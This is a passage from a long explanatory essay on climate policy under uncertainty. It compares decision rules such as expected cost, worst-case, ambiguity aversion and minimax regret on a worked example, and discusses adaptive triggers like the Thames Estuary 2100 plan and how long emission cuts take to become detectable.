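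The best policy is to act once the government is confident enough that the trend is upward. The confidence it needs rises over time, so the longer it has waited, the stronger the evidence it should require. More random variation in damage delays action, as the classic advice suggests, but a wider gap between the two possible trends brings action forward on average.

A wider gap between the possible trends adds urgency partly because the trends are easier to tell apart, and partly because average damage is higher. If damage per unit is equally likely to grow or decline at 1% a year, its average is about 13% higher after fifty years. At 2% a year, it is about 54% higher. Some of the extra urgency therefore comes from this worse outlook rather than from uncertainty itself.

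The timing result also covers only cases in which the government eventually acts. A wider gap makes the government more likely to act immediately, but also more likely never to act. Waiting would be less attractive if the government could start with a small cut and adjust it later, but it has only one permanent decision to make.

### What the theory leaves to the numbers

Theory shows that expecting to know more later is not, by itself, a reason to do less now or to do more. An argument for either must also identify a link between today's action and the cost of later action, and show that the link is strong. Investments in coal plants and solar panels create such links, as does the risk that an ice sheet will collapse. The strength of these links, the likelihood of severe damage and how much people dislike risk must be measured or judged, and models differ on them.

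Webster thought the dispute over waiting was mostly about how much damage to expect and how costly emission cuts would be. People who expect little damage and expensive cuts argue for delay, and people who expect the opposite argue for acting now. They would mostly hold the same positions even if they knew that nobody would learn anything for the next fifty years.

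## Choosing when the probabilities themselves are disputed

Two people can agree on every cost in the worked example and still want different policies because they disagree about *p*, the probability that the climate responds strongly to emissions. Suppose some experts put *p* as low as 0.2 and others as high as 0.6. Waiting is best if *p* is below 0.23, starting small is best between 0.23 and 0.5, and acting fully is best above 0.5, so experts could recommend any of the three.

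Never acting is the only option the government can reject without settling *p*, because waiting is at least as good in both cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every state. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among the remaining options, but these rules lead to different choices.

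### Averaging the experts

The simplest rule is to give every expert or model the same weight and minimise the expected cost. If their estimates are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, the average is 0.4, and the government should start small.

This rule is supported by a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which Heal and Millner (2014) explain in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*. Anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. These probabilities can be personal judgements, so poor evidence doesn't justify having none. Savage recommended the theory only for "small worlds", where people can think through the possible consequences before they act.

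The weights are hard to choose because climate models share methods and data, and Heal and Millner point out that nobody can objectively measure how much the models depend on one another. Suppose one study puts *p* at 0.2 and another at 0.6, and two more groups then publish slight variations on the second study. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the point at which acting fully is as good as starting small, even though the two new studies added no information.

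Weighting models by their past accuracy doesn't resolve the dispute over probabilities. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) notes that how well a model matches the historical record hasn't proved to be a guide to how well it predicts. It quotes the IPCC's conclusion that there is "no universal, robust method" for weighting climate models.

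An average also gives no weight to possibilities that nobody has thought of. According to Heal and Millner, scientists did not recognise until the 1990s that warming might disrupt the Atlantic's large-scale circulation. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give an example from monetary policy. Two economists represented the US Federal Reserve as averaging three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of those models did not exist yet, so the economists gave each a starting probability of 1%, which a real central bank could not have done.

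These are good objections to treating an average as knowledge, but they matter less for this decision, because any average between 0.23 and 0.5 leads to the same choice.

### Preparing for the worst probability

A more cautious government could list every value of *p* that fits the evidence, score each policy by its highest expected cost over that list, and choose the policy with the lowest score. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989. In the example, every policy costs more when the response is high, so each policy's expected cost is highest at 0.6, the largest value of *p* on the list. The expected cost is then 22.8 for acting fully, 23.6 for starting small and 28.4 for waiting, so the government acts fully.

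The margin is narrow and depends entirely on the most pessimistic expert. The government would start small if the highest credible value of *p* were 0.45, but its choice would not change if the most optimistic expert moved from 0.2 to 0.01.

Abraham Wald proposed an older version that uses no probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. These cost 30 for acting fully, 34 for starting small and 44 for waiting, so full action is again best. It would still be best if it cost 29 in the low case instead of 12, because its worst outcome would still be 30. Cai (2025) writes in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that policies chosen this way are often too conservative.

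The rule is easier to defend if the government can change course later. Heal and Millner describe how Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop applied it to Nordhaus's model in 1997, with one catastrophic scenario and one ordinary one. The planner could revise the policy in 2085, so the best plan was to prepare for the catastrophe until then and relax if the ordinary scenario turned out to be right. That plan is flexible in principle, but several decades of unnecessary caution could be expensive.

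One can soften Wald's rule by putting a weight of α on each policy's worst outcome and 1 − α on its best. With only two states, this achieves very little, because people who couldn't agree on *p* now have to agree on α. The score for acting fully, for example, is 12 + 18α, which is the earlier formula for expected cost with α in place of *p*.

### Aversion to unknown odds

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, and worst-case rules are an extreme form of this preference. Offered a bet on a fair coin or on a coin with an unknown bias, they choose the fair coin, whether they are betting on heads or on tails. No single probability of heads for the unknown coin can explain both choices. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to this preference in 1961, and economists call it ambiguity aversion.

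Many economists regard ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities, as a mistake. Ellsberg didn't, and several later theorists have argued that it can be rational when information is poor. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about this, much as they disagree about discount rates. They also cite an experiment modelled on Ellsberg's in which some climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity did not fit any single set of probabilities. Asking such scientists for a single distribution may make their beliefs look more precise than they are.

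The "smooth" model of ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff and two colleagues published in 2005, lies between averaging and the worst case. It scores a policy under each expert's probabilities, weights the experts, and penalises policies whose expected costs differ a lot from one expert to another. With two equally weighted experts, one simple version is

score = [½ × (expected cost at *p* = 0.2)ⁿ + ½ × (expected cost at *p* = 0.6)ⁿ]^(1/*n*)

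where a larger *n* means more aversion to ambiguity. The lowest score wins.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Act fully now | Start small | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*n* = 1) | 19.2 | 18.4 | 20.6 |
| Moderate (*n* = 2) | 19.5 | 19.1 | 22.0 |
| Strong (*n* = 4) | 20.1 | 20.3 | 24.1 |
| Extreme (worst case only) | 22.8 | 23.6 | 28.4 |

Unlike the worst-case rule, this one takes account of every expert. Its weakness is that the government must still weight the experts, which was the original problem, and must also agree on *n*.

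Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another approach for macroeconomics. The planner starts with a best guess and imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to make the chosen policy look as bad as possible. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the best guess:

score = highest value, over all *q*, of [expected cost at *q* − θ × distance of *q* from the best guess]

The distance is a statistical measure called relative entropy. In the example, suppose the best guess for the probability of a high response is 0.4. With θ at 20, the opponent raises that probability to 0.62 if the government acts fully, 0.71 if it starts small and 0.82 if it waits. Acting fully then scores 21.2 against 22.5 for starting small, and the lower score is better. With θ at 100, the opponent faces a heavy penalty for large changes to the probability, and starting small is the best choice.

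Heal and Millner think this approach suits a planner who clearly prefers one model but doubts its details. They find it less attractive when several very different models are serious candidates, as in climate policy. Later theory has tried to deal with both problems. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) separates a dislike of not knowing which model is right from the fear that every candidate model is wrong.

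Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*, applied Hansen's approach to a planner who divides investment between polluting capital, clean capital and research that makes a breakthrough in clean technology more likely. Three things are uncertain:

- **Warming per tonne.** They combined 9 models of the carbon cycle with 16 of temperature. The 144 results average 1.86 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 0.51 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly above the IPCC's best estimate.
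- **Damage.** The planner discovers how steep the damage curve is at some point between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming.
- **Technology.** Nobody knows when the breakthrough will come or how much it will help.

The imagined opponent multiplies the chance of each discovery by exp(−gain in welfare ÷ ξ), where ξ plays the role of θ. The planner therefore treats steep damage as more likely and a breakthrough as less likely. Barnett and colleagues find that this substantially changes investment in the different kinds of capital. A planner who doubts that a breakthrough will come has less reason to wait for one, but also sees research as a worse investment.

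### Minimising the largest regret

Savage also advocated a rule based on regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the state that occurs. In the example, the lowest cost is 30 if the response is high and 5 if it is low.

| Policy | Regret, high response | Regret, low response | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Start small | 4 | 3 | 4 |
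| Wait ten years | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Never act | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Starting small has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule selects it. The worst-case rule led to full action because the high case is expensive whatever the government does. Regret counts only the part of that expense that a different choice would have avoided. For this reason Heal and Millner, like Cai, describe minimax regret as less conservative than the worst-case rule.

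However, the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would cost 25 if the response is high and 40 if it is low. Its maximum regret is 35, the highest of any option, and its expected cost would be lower than that of full action only if *p* were above 0.85. But adding the programme to the list reduces the best possible cost in the high case from 30 to 25. The maximum regret from starting small rises to 9, while that from acting fully stays at 7, so a government minimising its maximum regret should now act fully. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding proposals to the list.

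Minimax regret also ignores likelihood. A model that one scientist barely believes counts as much as one that everybody accepts, as long as the analysis includes both. Heal and Millner regard this as an advantage when there is no information about probabilities and a disadvantage when there is some. They think such rules suit local adaptation better than global policy because local climate predictions are the least informative.

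Dominitz and Manski try to fix this by giving each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 and multiplying the regret by it. Unlike probabilities, these weights needn't add up to 1, so raising one doesn't require lowering another. In the example, waiting becomes the best choice if the high case gets less than about 21% of the low case's weight, and full action becomes the best choice if the low case gets less than about 57% of the high case's weight. Otherwise, starting small remains best. The government still has to choose the weights, but even large errors in them may not change the policy.

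DeCanio and colleagues applied minimax regret to a dispute about values as well as facts. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 possible states of the world. The options were the best policy for each state and a policy of no cuts. In each of nine settings for damage and the cost of cutting emissions, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate. It kept warming below 2 °C, relative to 1900–1910, in seven of the nine settings, and the two exceptions were among the three settings with the most expensive cuts.

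Their figures for one climate model help to explain the low rate. With a discount rate of 1%, doing nothing cost 42% of the present value of future world output, while the best policy cost 3.5%. With a rate of 5%, the costs were 0.8% and 0.5%. Doing nothing is therefore a much bigger mistake if the 1% rate is right than if the 5% rate is.

DeCanio and colleagues hope that people with different values could accept this rule, since it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. The rule doesn't treat the groups quite equally, though, because people with a low discount rate give distant losses more weight, so their potential regrets are larger and influence the result more. The baseline also assumes very high emissions for the rest of this century, similar to the pathway that modellers dropped as implausible in 2026.

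### A hundred models and one policy

The most extensive recent application of regret to climate policy is Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 integrated assessment models from published parts: five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions. They then proceeded as follows:

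1. Find the path of emission cuts that gives the highest expected welfare in each model.
2. Test all 100 paths in all 100 models, which makes 10,000 combinations.
3. Calculate the regret in each combination, by comparing the path with the best one for that model.
4. Choose the path whose largest regret is smallest.

The chosen path reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, after which people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. About 80% of the other paths take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Peak warming under the chosen path averages 2.2 °C across the models and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 °C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming reaches as much as 5 °C. When Rennels and colleagues gave every model equal weight and maximised average welfare, the resulting path reached full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later.

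They attribute the faster path to an asymmetry in regret. Emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount brings about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Five hundred billion tonnes of carbon is equal to about 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or more than forty years of current emissions.

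Most of the asymmetry comes from the damage functions and the socioeconomic scenarios. Four of the damage functions reduce output in the year the warming occurs. The fifth, from a 2015 paper by Marshall Burke and two colleagues, reduces economic growth, so the losses accumulate. If warming took 0.2 percentage points off growth every year, output would be about 18% lower after a century. Models with this kind of damage produce the highest regrets, especially when the planner has relied on a low-emissions scenario and the world follows a high-emissions one.

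The result is therefore sensitive to one disputed function. Rennels and colleagues ran it to 2300, far beyond the period such functions are usually meant to cover. Without limits, warming would have made some cold countries thousands of times richer in the model, so they capped gains at 500% of a country's output and losses at 100%. Someone who doubts that warming permanently reduces growth should expect the rule to recommend slower cuts.

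The comparison to equal weighting also has a problem. Rennels and colleagues chose another path by minimising average regret, and it also reached full decarbonisation in 2050. They see this as evidence that the finding is not very sensitive to the form of regret. But with equal weights, average regret ranks policies exactly as average welfare does, so minimising one and maximising the other should give the same path if both choose from the same options. In the worked example with *p* at 0.5, every policy's average regret is 17.5 below its expected cost.

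The regret rules could pick only from the 100 existing paths, while the equal-weight path was an additional one, optimised separately. The thirty-year gap between the equal-weight path and the path with the lowest average regret must come from this difference in options or from numerical error, because attitudes to regret can't explain it. Some of the gap between the equal-weight and minimax paths may have the same cause. The asymmetry between emitting too much and too little doesn't depend on this comparison.

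Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their analysis assumes that nobody learns anything or changes a policy after it starts, and it leaves out most climate tipping points. Both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from Nordhaus's model, and they differ mainly in whether net removal of carbon dioxide becomes possible after 2050 or only after 2100. The main findings held at a higher discount rate, but Rennels and colleagues expect that a sufficiently high rate would weaken the asymmetry.

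Finally, they used regret only for differences between models and took ordinary averages over the uncertain numbers within each model. Cai cites a comparison of six climate-economy models in which uncertainty about the numbers mattered more than differences between the models, at least for estimates such as the social cost of carbon. If that holds here too, they applied the more cautious method only to the smaller part of the uncertainty.

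### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

Expected value can also recommend strong action if the worst outcomes are bad enough. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman described the extreme case, which he called the dismal theorem. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, the theorem shows that the premium people should pay to avoid a risk can be infinite when the uncertainty has no upper bound.

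With a relative risk aversion of 2, each halving of people's consumption roughly doubles the loss of utility. If each further halving is a third as likely as the one before, it adds two-thirds as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely as the one before, it adds the same amount, and the total is infinite. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme values falls this slowly. The long upper tail of climate sensitivity could be of this kind.

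Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The calculation supports him, since the expected loss becomes finite if the tail is slightly thinner, aversion to risk is lower, or there is any limit on how bad the outcome can be. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would also justify spending nearly everything on any similar risk, such as an asteroid impact, and a government couldn't use it to decide how to divide its money between such risks.

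Weitzman had a good answer to part of this objection. Once the analyst sets a limit on the loss, the recommended policy can depend heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what it should be. The same is true of the damage curve. According to Cai, Weitzman suggested that 6 °C of warming would destroy half of world output. The curve in the 2013 version of Nordhaus's model implies a loss of about a tenth. Both curves can fit the little that economists know about mild warming, but the choice between them makes a large difference to the carbon price.

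Extreme outcomes matter less in deciding whether to wait than in deciding whether to act at all, because a government that responds once it has precise estimates avoids the worst of the damage. Weitzman's argument counts against a ten-year delay only if the delay itself makes a catastrophe more likely or the government might not respond in time. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the shape of the probability distribution's tail.

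### The precautionary principle

Under the strict precautionary principle, nobody should do something that might cause serious harm until it has been shown to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this forbids both action and inaction. Emissions might cause serious harm, but so might a rapid end to fossil fuels if it left people poorer or without reliable power.

The example illustrates his objection. If a total cost above 25 counts as serious harm, the principle forbids all four policies, because even full action costs 30 when the response is high. If the threshold is 40, the principle forbids both waiting and never acting but allows the other two policies. The principle cannot be applied until someone chooses a threshold.

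Some defenders have answered by adopting a milder principle, like the one in the 1992 climate convention, that uncertainty alone is no reason to postpone action. This version doesn't forbid anything, so Sunstein's charge doesn't apply. But Koonin accepts it too, so it can't settle the argument with him about expensive measures.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead proposed limiting the principle to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by guarding against the worst outcome. This is a reasonable defence of the worst-case rule, and the dispute becomes whether the last condition is met. In the example, full action costs at most 7 more than necessary. Someone like Curry, who expects rapid cuts to do a lot of harm, would deny that this sacrifice is small.

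Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, added a consistency test. A precaution fails if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it would also forbid it. A modest carbon tax should pass easily. Putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere might not, because it could disrupt rainfall, causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. With this test, the principle can rule out some precautions without ruling out all of them, though people still have to judge which harms are credible.

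Dominitz and Manski offer a more formal approach to dangers that nobody has identified. They add a "none of the above" state to the list of possible states and ask the government to assume limits on how good or bad each policy could be in that state. They illustrate this with the precautionary principle. The limits are guesses, but people can at least see them and argue about them.

### When uncertainty favours doing less

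Heal and Millner report work with Simon Dietz showing that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of abatement. An ambiguity-averse planner gives more weight to the models in which people end up badly off. If cutting another tonne does more good in those models than in the others, the planner cuts more. If it does less good there, for instance because the damage has become unavoidable, the planner cuts less. In their runs of Nordhaus's model with an uncertain climate sensitivity, ambiguity aversion made cuts more valuable, sometimes dramatically.

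Uncertainty about economic growth can have the opposite effect. Cai describes a version of Nordhaus's model in which growth is random and people are fairly willing to shift consumption between periods. In that version, greater aversion to risk lowers the social cost of carbon. A likely reason is that damage in the model is a share of output, so emission cuts bring the largest benefits when people are already rich and offer little insurance against a weak economy. When Cai and colleagues included only the risk of a climate tipping point, greater risk aversion always raised the social cost of carbon.

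Passing a tipping point can weaken the case for cutting emissions. In the same model, the social cost of carbon drops immediately after the planet passes its only tipping point, because cuts can no longer prevent it. When there are several connected tipping points, passing one can raise the social cost of carbon if doing so makes the others more likely.

The best reason for doing less is uncertainty about what the cuts will cost. Suppose cutting emissions might cost twice as much as the worked example assumes, and the government finds out within ten years. The maximum regret is then 17 for acting fully, 7 for starting small and 18 for waiting, so starting small is still best by that measure, though full action still has the least bad worst case.

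If the cuts might cost five times as much, both rules favour waiting. The maximum regret is 47 for acting fully, 19 for starting small and 14 for waiting. The worst outcome is 70 for either kind of early action and 60 for waiting, because a government that has waited can decide that the cuts are no longer worth making.

A factor of five is a lot, and costs can also turn out much lower than expected, as they did for solar panels. But the Kyoto forecasts show how far apart estimates of a policy's cost can be. Rennels and colleagues included five damage functions but only two closely related versions of the cost of cutting emissions, so they had many chances to find that weak action could be a terrible mistake and few to find the same about strong action.

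## Designing a policy that can be revised

In the worked example, starting small had the smallest maximum regret and, at middling probabilities, the lowest expected cost. Both results depend on a second step ten years later. A law that provides only for the small start leaves that step to whoever is in power by then. To make the step likely, a government has to decide in advance what it will monitor, at what reading it will act, and what it will then do.

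### Looking for the ways a plan can fail

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision making to find the weak points of a plan before it starts. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, recommend testing the options first and seeking agreement only on the decision, not on a forecast. The steps are:

1. List the options, and the goals by which people will judge them. Nobody has to settle yet how much each goal counts.
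2. Run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding which are more likely.
3. Find out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. Amend the option to deal with those conditions, for instance by adding another measure or a trigger.
5. Run the amended option through the futures again, and repeat until people can accept the weaknesses that remain.

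Kalra and colleagues describe a water agency in southern California that tested its long-term plan in 200 futures. The plan did badly mainly in futures where the region became drier, climate change reduced imported water, and less rain reached the groundwater. The managers could then discuss how to prepare for that combination, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast.

In the worked example, this kind of search would show that starting small fails if there is still no answer after ten years, or if the government gets an answer and ignores it. An amendment should address both failures.

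The method has no rule for choosing the best policy, and the conditions that matter differ from one policy to another. Helgeson notes that a grouping of possible futures made for one policy may suit another less well, which is one reason to repeat the steps after every amendment. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* explains that analysts who have credible probabilities can still assign them to the same set of futures afterwards and calculate expected values as usual.

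Adaptive pathways, a related method that Dutch water planners helped develop, focuses on the order in which measures are taken. The planner draws something like a metro map, where each line is a measure and ends where that measure stops working. Junctions show which other measures could take over. ICF's *Ramping-up climate adaptation through a “pathways” approach* gives a small example from the Los Angeles transit agency. If the number of very hot days or lift breakdowns passes a threshold, the agency will add cooling equipment to its lifts, and past a further threshold it may replace them with a heat-resistant design. Robust decision making is better for finding out why a plan fails, while a pathways map shows more clearly which early choices would rule out later ones.

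### Fixed and revisable policies in climate models

Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two ways to spend the decade from 1992 to 2002. The moderate start consisted of energy conservation only. The aggressive start added a switch to other fuels. After 2002, the world would follow the cheapest path to a chosen limit on warming. Which start cost less overall depended on that limit and on climate sensitivity:

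| Climate sensitivity | The moderate start is cheaper if the limit is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 2.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C |

With a limit of 2 °C, the aggressive start was clearly cheaper at a sensitivity of 4.5 °C and slightly cheaper at 2.5 °C. For a sensitivity of 3 °C, the IPCC's current best estimate, a straight line between the first two rows gives a threshold of about 2.3 °C, so the aggressive start was cheaper there too. Someone who wanted the moderate start in 1992 therefore had to accept more warming or expect a fairly low climate sensitivity. Even the moderate start required some action, though, and the comparison assumes that the world kept to the plan after 2002.

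In 1996, Lempert, Schlesinger and Steven Bankes compared two fixed policies with an adaptive one that could be revised. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* summarises the results. The fixed policy "Do-a-Little" made no cuts in the near term, while "Emissions-Stabilization" held global emissions close to their 1990 level until the middle of the century. The adaptive policy began between the two, and could then cut emissions at least as fast as the stricter one if damage rose or the cost of cutting fell quickly enough. The researchers tested all three in futures with high and low damage and with fast and slow technical progress. On average, the adaptive policy did much better than either fixed policy unless people could predict the future with roughly 95% accuracy.

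This comparison is a little unfair to the fixed policies, because no real government would stick to "Do-a-Little" for decades while damage mounted. Conventional analysts could also recalculate the best policy every few years. Lempert and Schlesinger answer that analysts should then study how to manage the revisions, since that is what governments actually have to do. That seems right, but the 95% figure is better evidence against fixed policies than for any particular first step.

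A follow-up study added natural swings in the climate, which could hide a dangerous trend or create a false one. Adaptive policies still performed well in most cases. The study also found that the less a government cuts emissions at first, the less evidence of damage it should require before tightening the policy. People with different expectations about the future disagreed most about the first cuts and least about how readily to respond when clean technology gets cheaper.

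*Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures* (Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2021) tested a more precise rule in a version of Nordhaus's model. Every five years, the rule sets emissions cuts based on the latest global temperature and its change over the previous five years. Cuts can deepen by at most four percentage points a year and can't be relaxed before emissions reach zero. Compared with a fixed schedule with the same expected spending, the rule reduced the chance of more than 3 °C of warming by a quarter and of more than 4 °C by half. When climate sensitivity and damage were both high, it avoided losses worth up to 10% of today's consumption.

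The gains disappeared at the extremes, since a government that is already cutting as fast as it can, or that refuses to cut at all, has nothing to adjust. The estimated gains are also probably too large, because the model leaves out El Niños, volcanic eruptions and measurement errors, which makes each temperature reading much more informative about the climate than a real one would be.

### Triggers on the Thames

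London's flood defences are the best-known working example of triggers. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The planners didn't know how much the sea would rise by 2100, so they worked out which defences would cope with different amounts, from less than a metre to several metres, and how long each would take to build. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. In 2023, after a ten-year review, it moved the date for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to decide by 2040 what should replace or strengthen the Barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070.

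The Barrier's closure record shows why one indicator is not enough. Its engineers want to keep closures below about 50 a year. The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14 and once the following winter. Forty-one of the 50 closures were to make room for floodwater coming down the river after exceptional rain. If the plan had required a new barrier after any year with 40 closures, one wet winter would have committed the country to spending billions of pounds.

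A higher flood wall holds back the water regardless of why the sea rose, so London can wait to build one until the sea reaches a set level, provided there is still enough time to finish it. Cutting emissions at that point would not bring the sea back down, so the trigger for emission cuts has to come much earlier in the chain from emissions to damage.

### Setting the trigger early enough

A trigger has to leave time to confirm the reading and to respond:

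trigger = limit − fastest plausible rate of change × (years to confirm + years to respond)

If confirming a trend in sea-level rise takes 5 years and building takes 15, the sea could rise by 20 cm in that time, at 1 cm a year. For a wall that can cope with a rise of 60 cm, this process should therefore begin when the sea has risen by 40 cm.

Suppose the world wanted to stay below 2 °C and planned to start cutting emissions only when human-induced warming reached a trigger level. If emissions then fell steadily to zero over 30 years, the world would emit about another 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would add 0.27 °C at the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, or 0.38 °C at the top of its likely range. If other gases added another 0.1 °C, the trigger would have to be about 1.6 °C in the first case and 1.5 °C in the second. At the current pace, human-induced warming will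 reach 1.6 °C in about ten years and 1.5 °C in about six.

The range for 2025 already extends to 1.7 °C, so nobody could tell with any confidence whether the world had reached the trigger. Demanding more confidence would reduce the risk of a false alarm, but it would also use up the time the trigger was meant to leave.

### How long emission cuts take to show in the temperature

Global temperature is even less useful for judging whether a government's policies are working. Keeping 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air would lower the temperature by less than a third of the gap between observed and human-induced warming in 2024.

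*Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits due to climate inertia and variability* (2013) compared simulations with strong emissions cuts to simulations with weaker cuts. The median time before the difference showed in temperature was 25 to 30 years globally and 30 to 45 years for individual regions. Requiring 95% confidence moved detection towards the end of the century.

Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, asked the same question for each gas separately. They took the warming from a simple climate model, added natural variability from 32 runs of a complex one, and looked for the first year in which cuts begun in 2020 made a statistically significant difference to global temperature.

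| Cuts from 2020 | Carbon dioxide | Methane |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions stop at once | 2033 | 2039 |
| Emissions fall by 5% a year | 2044 | 2055 |
| Emissions follow a low-emissions scenario | 2047 | 2050 |

Even if people had stopped emitting carbon dioxide overnight, the effect on temperature would have taken 13 years to show. The effect of stopping sulphur emissions would have shown by 2026, but as extra warming. A government that judged coal plant closures by the temperature could therefore conclude that they were doing harm.

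Warming may even speed up in the first years of strong emissions cuts. In work by the German climate scientist Jochem Marotzke, which Samset and colleagues discuss, about a third of 100 simulations with strong cuts warmed faster in 2021–2035 than in 2006–2020. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Quantifying the Irreducible Uncertainty in Near-Term Climate Projections* warns that this would produce the reverse of the dispute over the 2000s slowdown in warming that Koonin relied on in 2014. Opponents of the cuts could correctly point out that warming had been faster for 15 years.

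Better statistics can shorten the wait to see how emissions cuts affect temperature. Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*, removed the effect of shifting ocean temperatures from the record. This lowered the estimated warming rate for 2011–2020 from 0.35 to 0.24 °C per decade, and in simulations it made the effect of strong cuts visible earlier. Shmuel, Schwind and colleagues (2026), in *Climate mitigation benefits emerge within a decade*, trained a machine-learning program on maps of monthly land temperature from climate models. The program could distinguish a low-emissions scenario from a medium one after about 9 years, give or take 6, while a method using only the global average took about 30 years.

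That is a big improvement, and it weakens the claim that nobody could see any benefit for a generation. But the program was trained on simulations, and climate models still don't match the observed pattern of warming in places such as the tropical Pacific. A government that tied its policy to the program's output would be relying on the models' regional pattern being right.

Each tonne of emissions avoided reduces warming within about a decade, whether or not anyone can detect the difference by then. Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation*, challenged some of the conclusions that Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund had drawn from the long delays in detection.

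### Better things to watch

The concentration of carbon dioxide responds to changes in emissions sooner than temperature does, but it also varies because forests and oceans absorb very different amounts of carbon from year to year. Peters, Le Quéré and colleagues (2017), in *Towards real-time verification of CO2 emissions*, note that fossil emissions were flat from 2014 to 2016, yet the concentration rose by a record of nearly 3 parts per million in both 2015 and 2016. The El Niño of those years had made the land hotter and drier, so plants took up less carbon. Peters and colleagues estimate that if emissions went from growing 1% a year to staying level, the change would take 10 years to show in the concentration with 68% probability, and 20 years with 95%. Both periods are longer than the five years between the Paris Agreement's stocktakes.

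Spring, Ilyina and Marotzke (2020), in *Inherent uncertainty disguises attribution of reduced atmospheric CO2 growth*, found similar delays in 100 runs of one model. With cuts beginning in 2020, carbon dioxide still rose faster in 2021–2025 than in the previous five years in 30 of the runs, compared with 52 without cuts. A slowdown in the first five years would be weak evidence of success, because it happens in 48% of runs without cuts. It took ten years before cuts were practically certain to produce a slowdown, and sixteen before it was practically certain that a slowdown would not have happened without them.

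Deeper emissions cuts can be detected in the atmosphere sooner. Carleton University's *Atmospheric verification of emissions reductions on paths to deep decarbonization* (2023) reports that, in a study of 226 scenarios, detection took 11 to 16 years on paths that limit warming to 1.5 °C and at least a decade longer on paths to 2 °C. Small initial cuts are therefore harder to evaluate from atmospheric measurements, which is a disadvantage for a strategy of starting small and learning from the results.

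| What to watch | Useful for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Checking a policy within a year or two | Recessions, fuel prices, weather |
| Carbon dioxide concentration | Checking the world's reported emissions | El Niño and other swings in natural uptake |
| Global temperature | Updating estimates of climate sensitivity, slowly | Natural variability; falling aerosol pollution |
| Energy imbalance | Seeing how fast the whole planet is gaining heat | Falling aerosol pollution; gaps in the satellite record |
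| Technology costs | Deciding when to tighten a policy cheaply | Temporary subsidies and shortages |

*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* calls emissions "probably a very poor signpost", because in the short term they depend more on economic growth than on climate policy. The pandemic in 2020 and this year's energy shock both support that. But the objection applies most to a country's total emissions. A government can judge a rule for cars by the emissions of new cars, and a rule for power stations by the carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. A recession changes those figures much less than it changes the total.

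Upper-atmosphere temperature may be another early indicator, because carbon dioxide cools the upper atmosphere strongly and natural variability there is small. The climate scientist Andrea Steiner told CNN that it could show early whether emission cuts were working. Like the energy imbalance, it would reflect the combined effect of all countries, so no government could use it to judge its own policy.

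Technology costs have a different advantage as a trigger, because people who expect little climate damage and people who expect a lot can both agree to cut emissions more if doing so becomes cheap. This fits the finding that the two groups differ least on how to respond to innovation. But such a trigger responds only to falling costs, so a government also needs one that responds to bad news about the climate.

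### What to start now and what to test first

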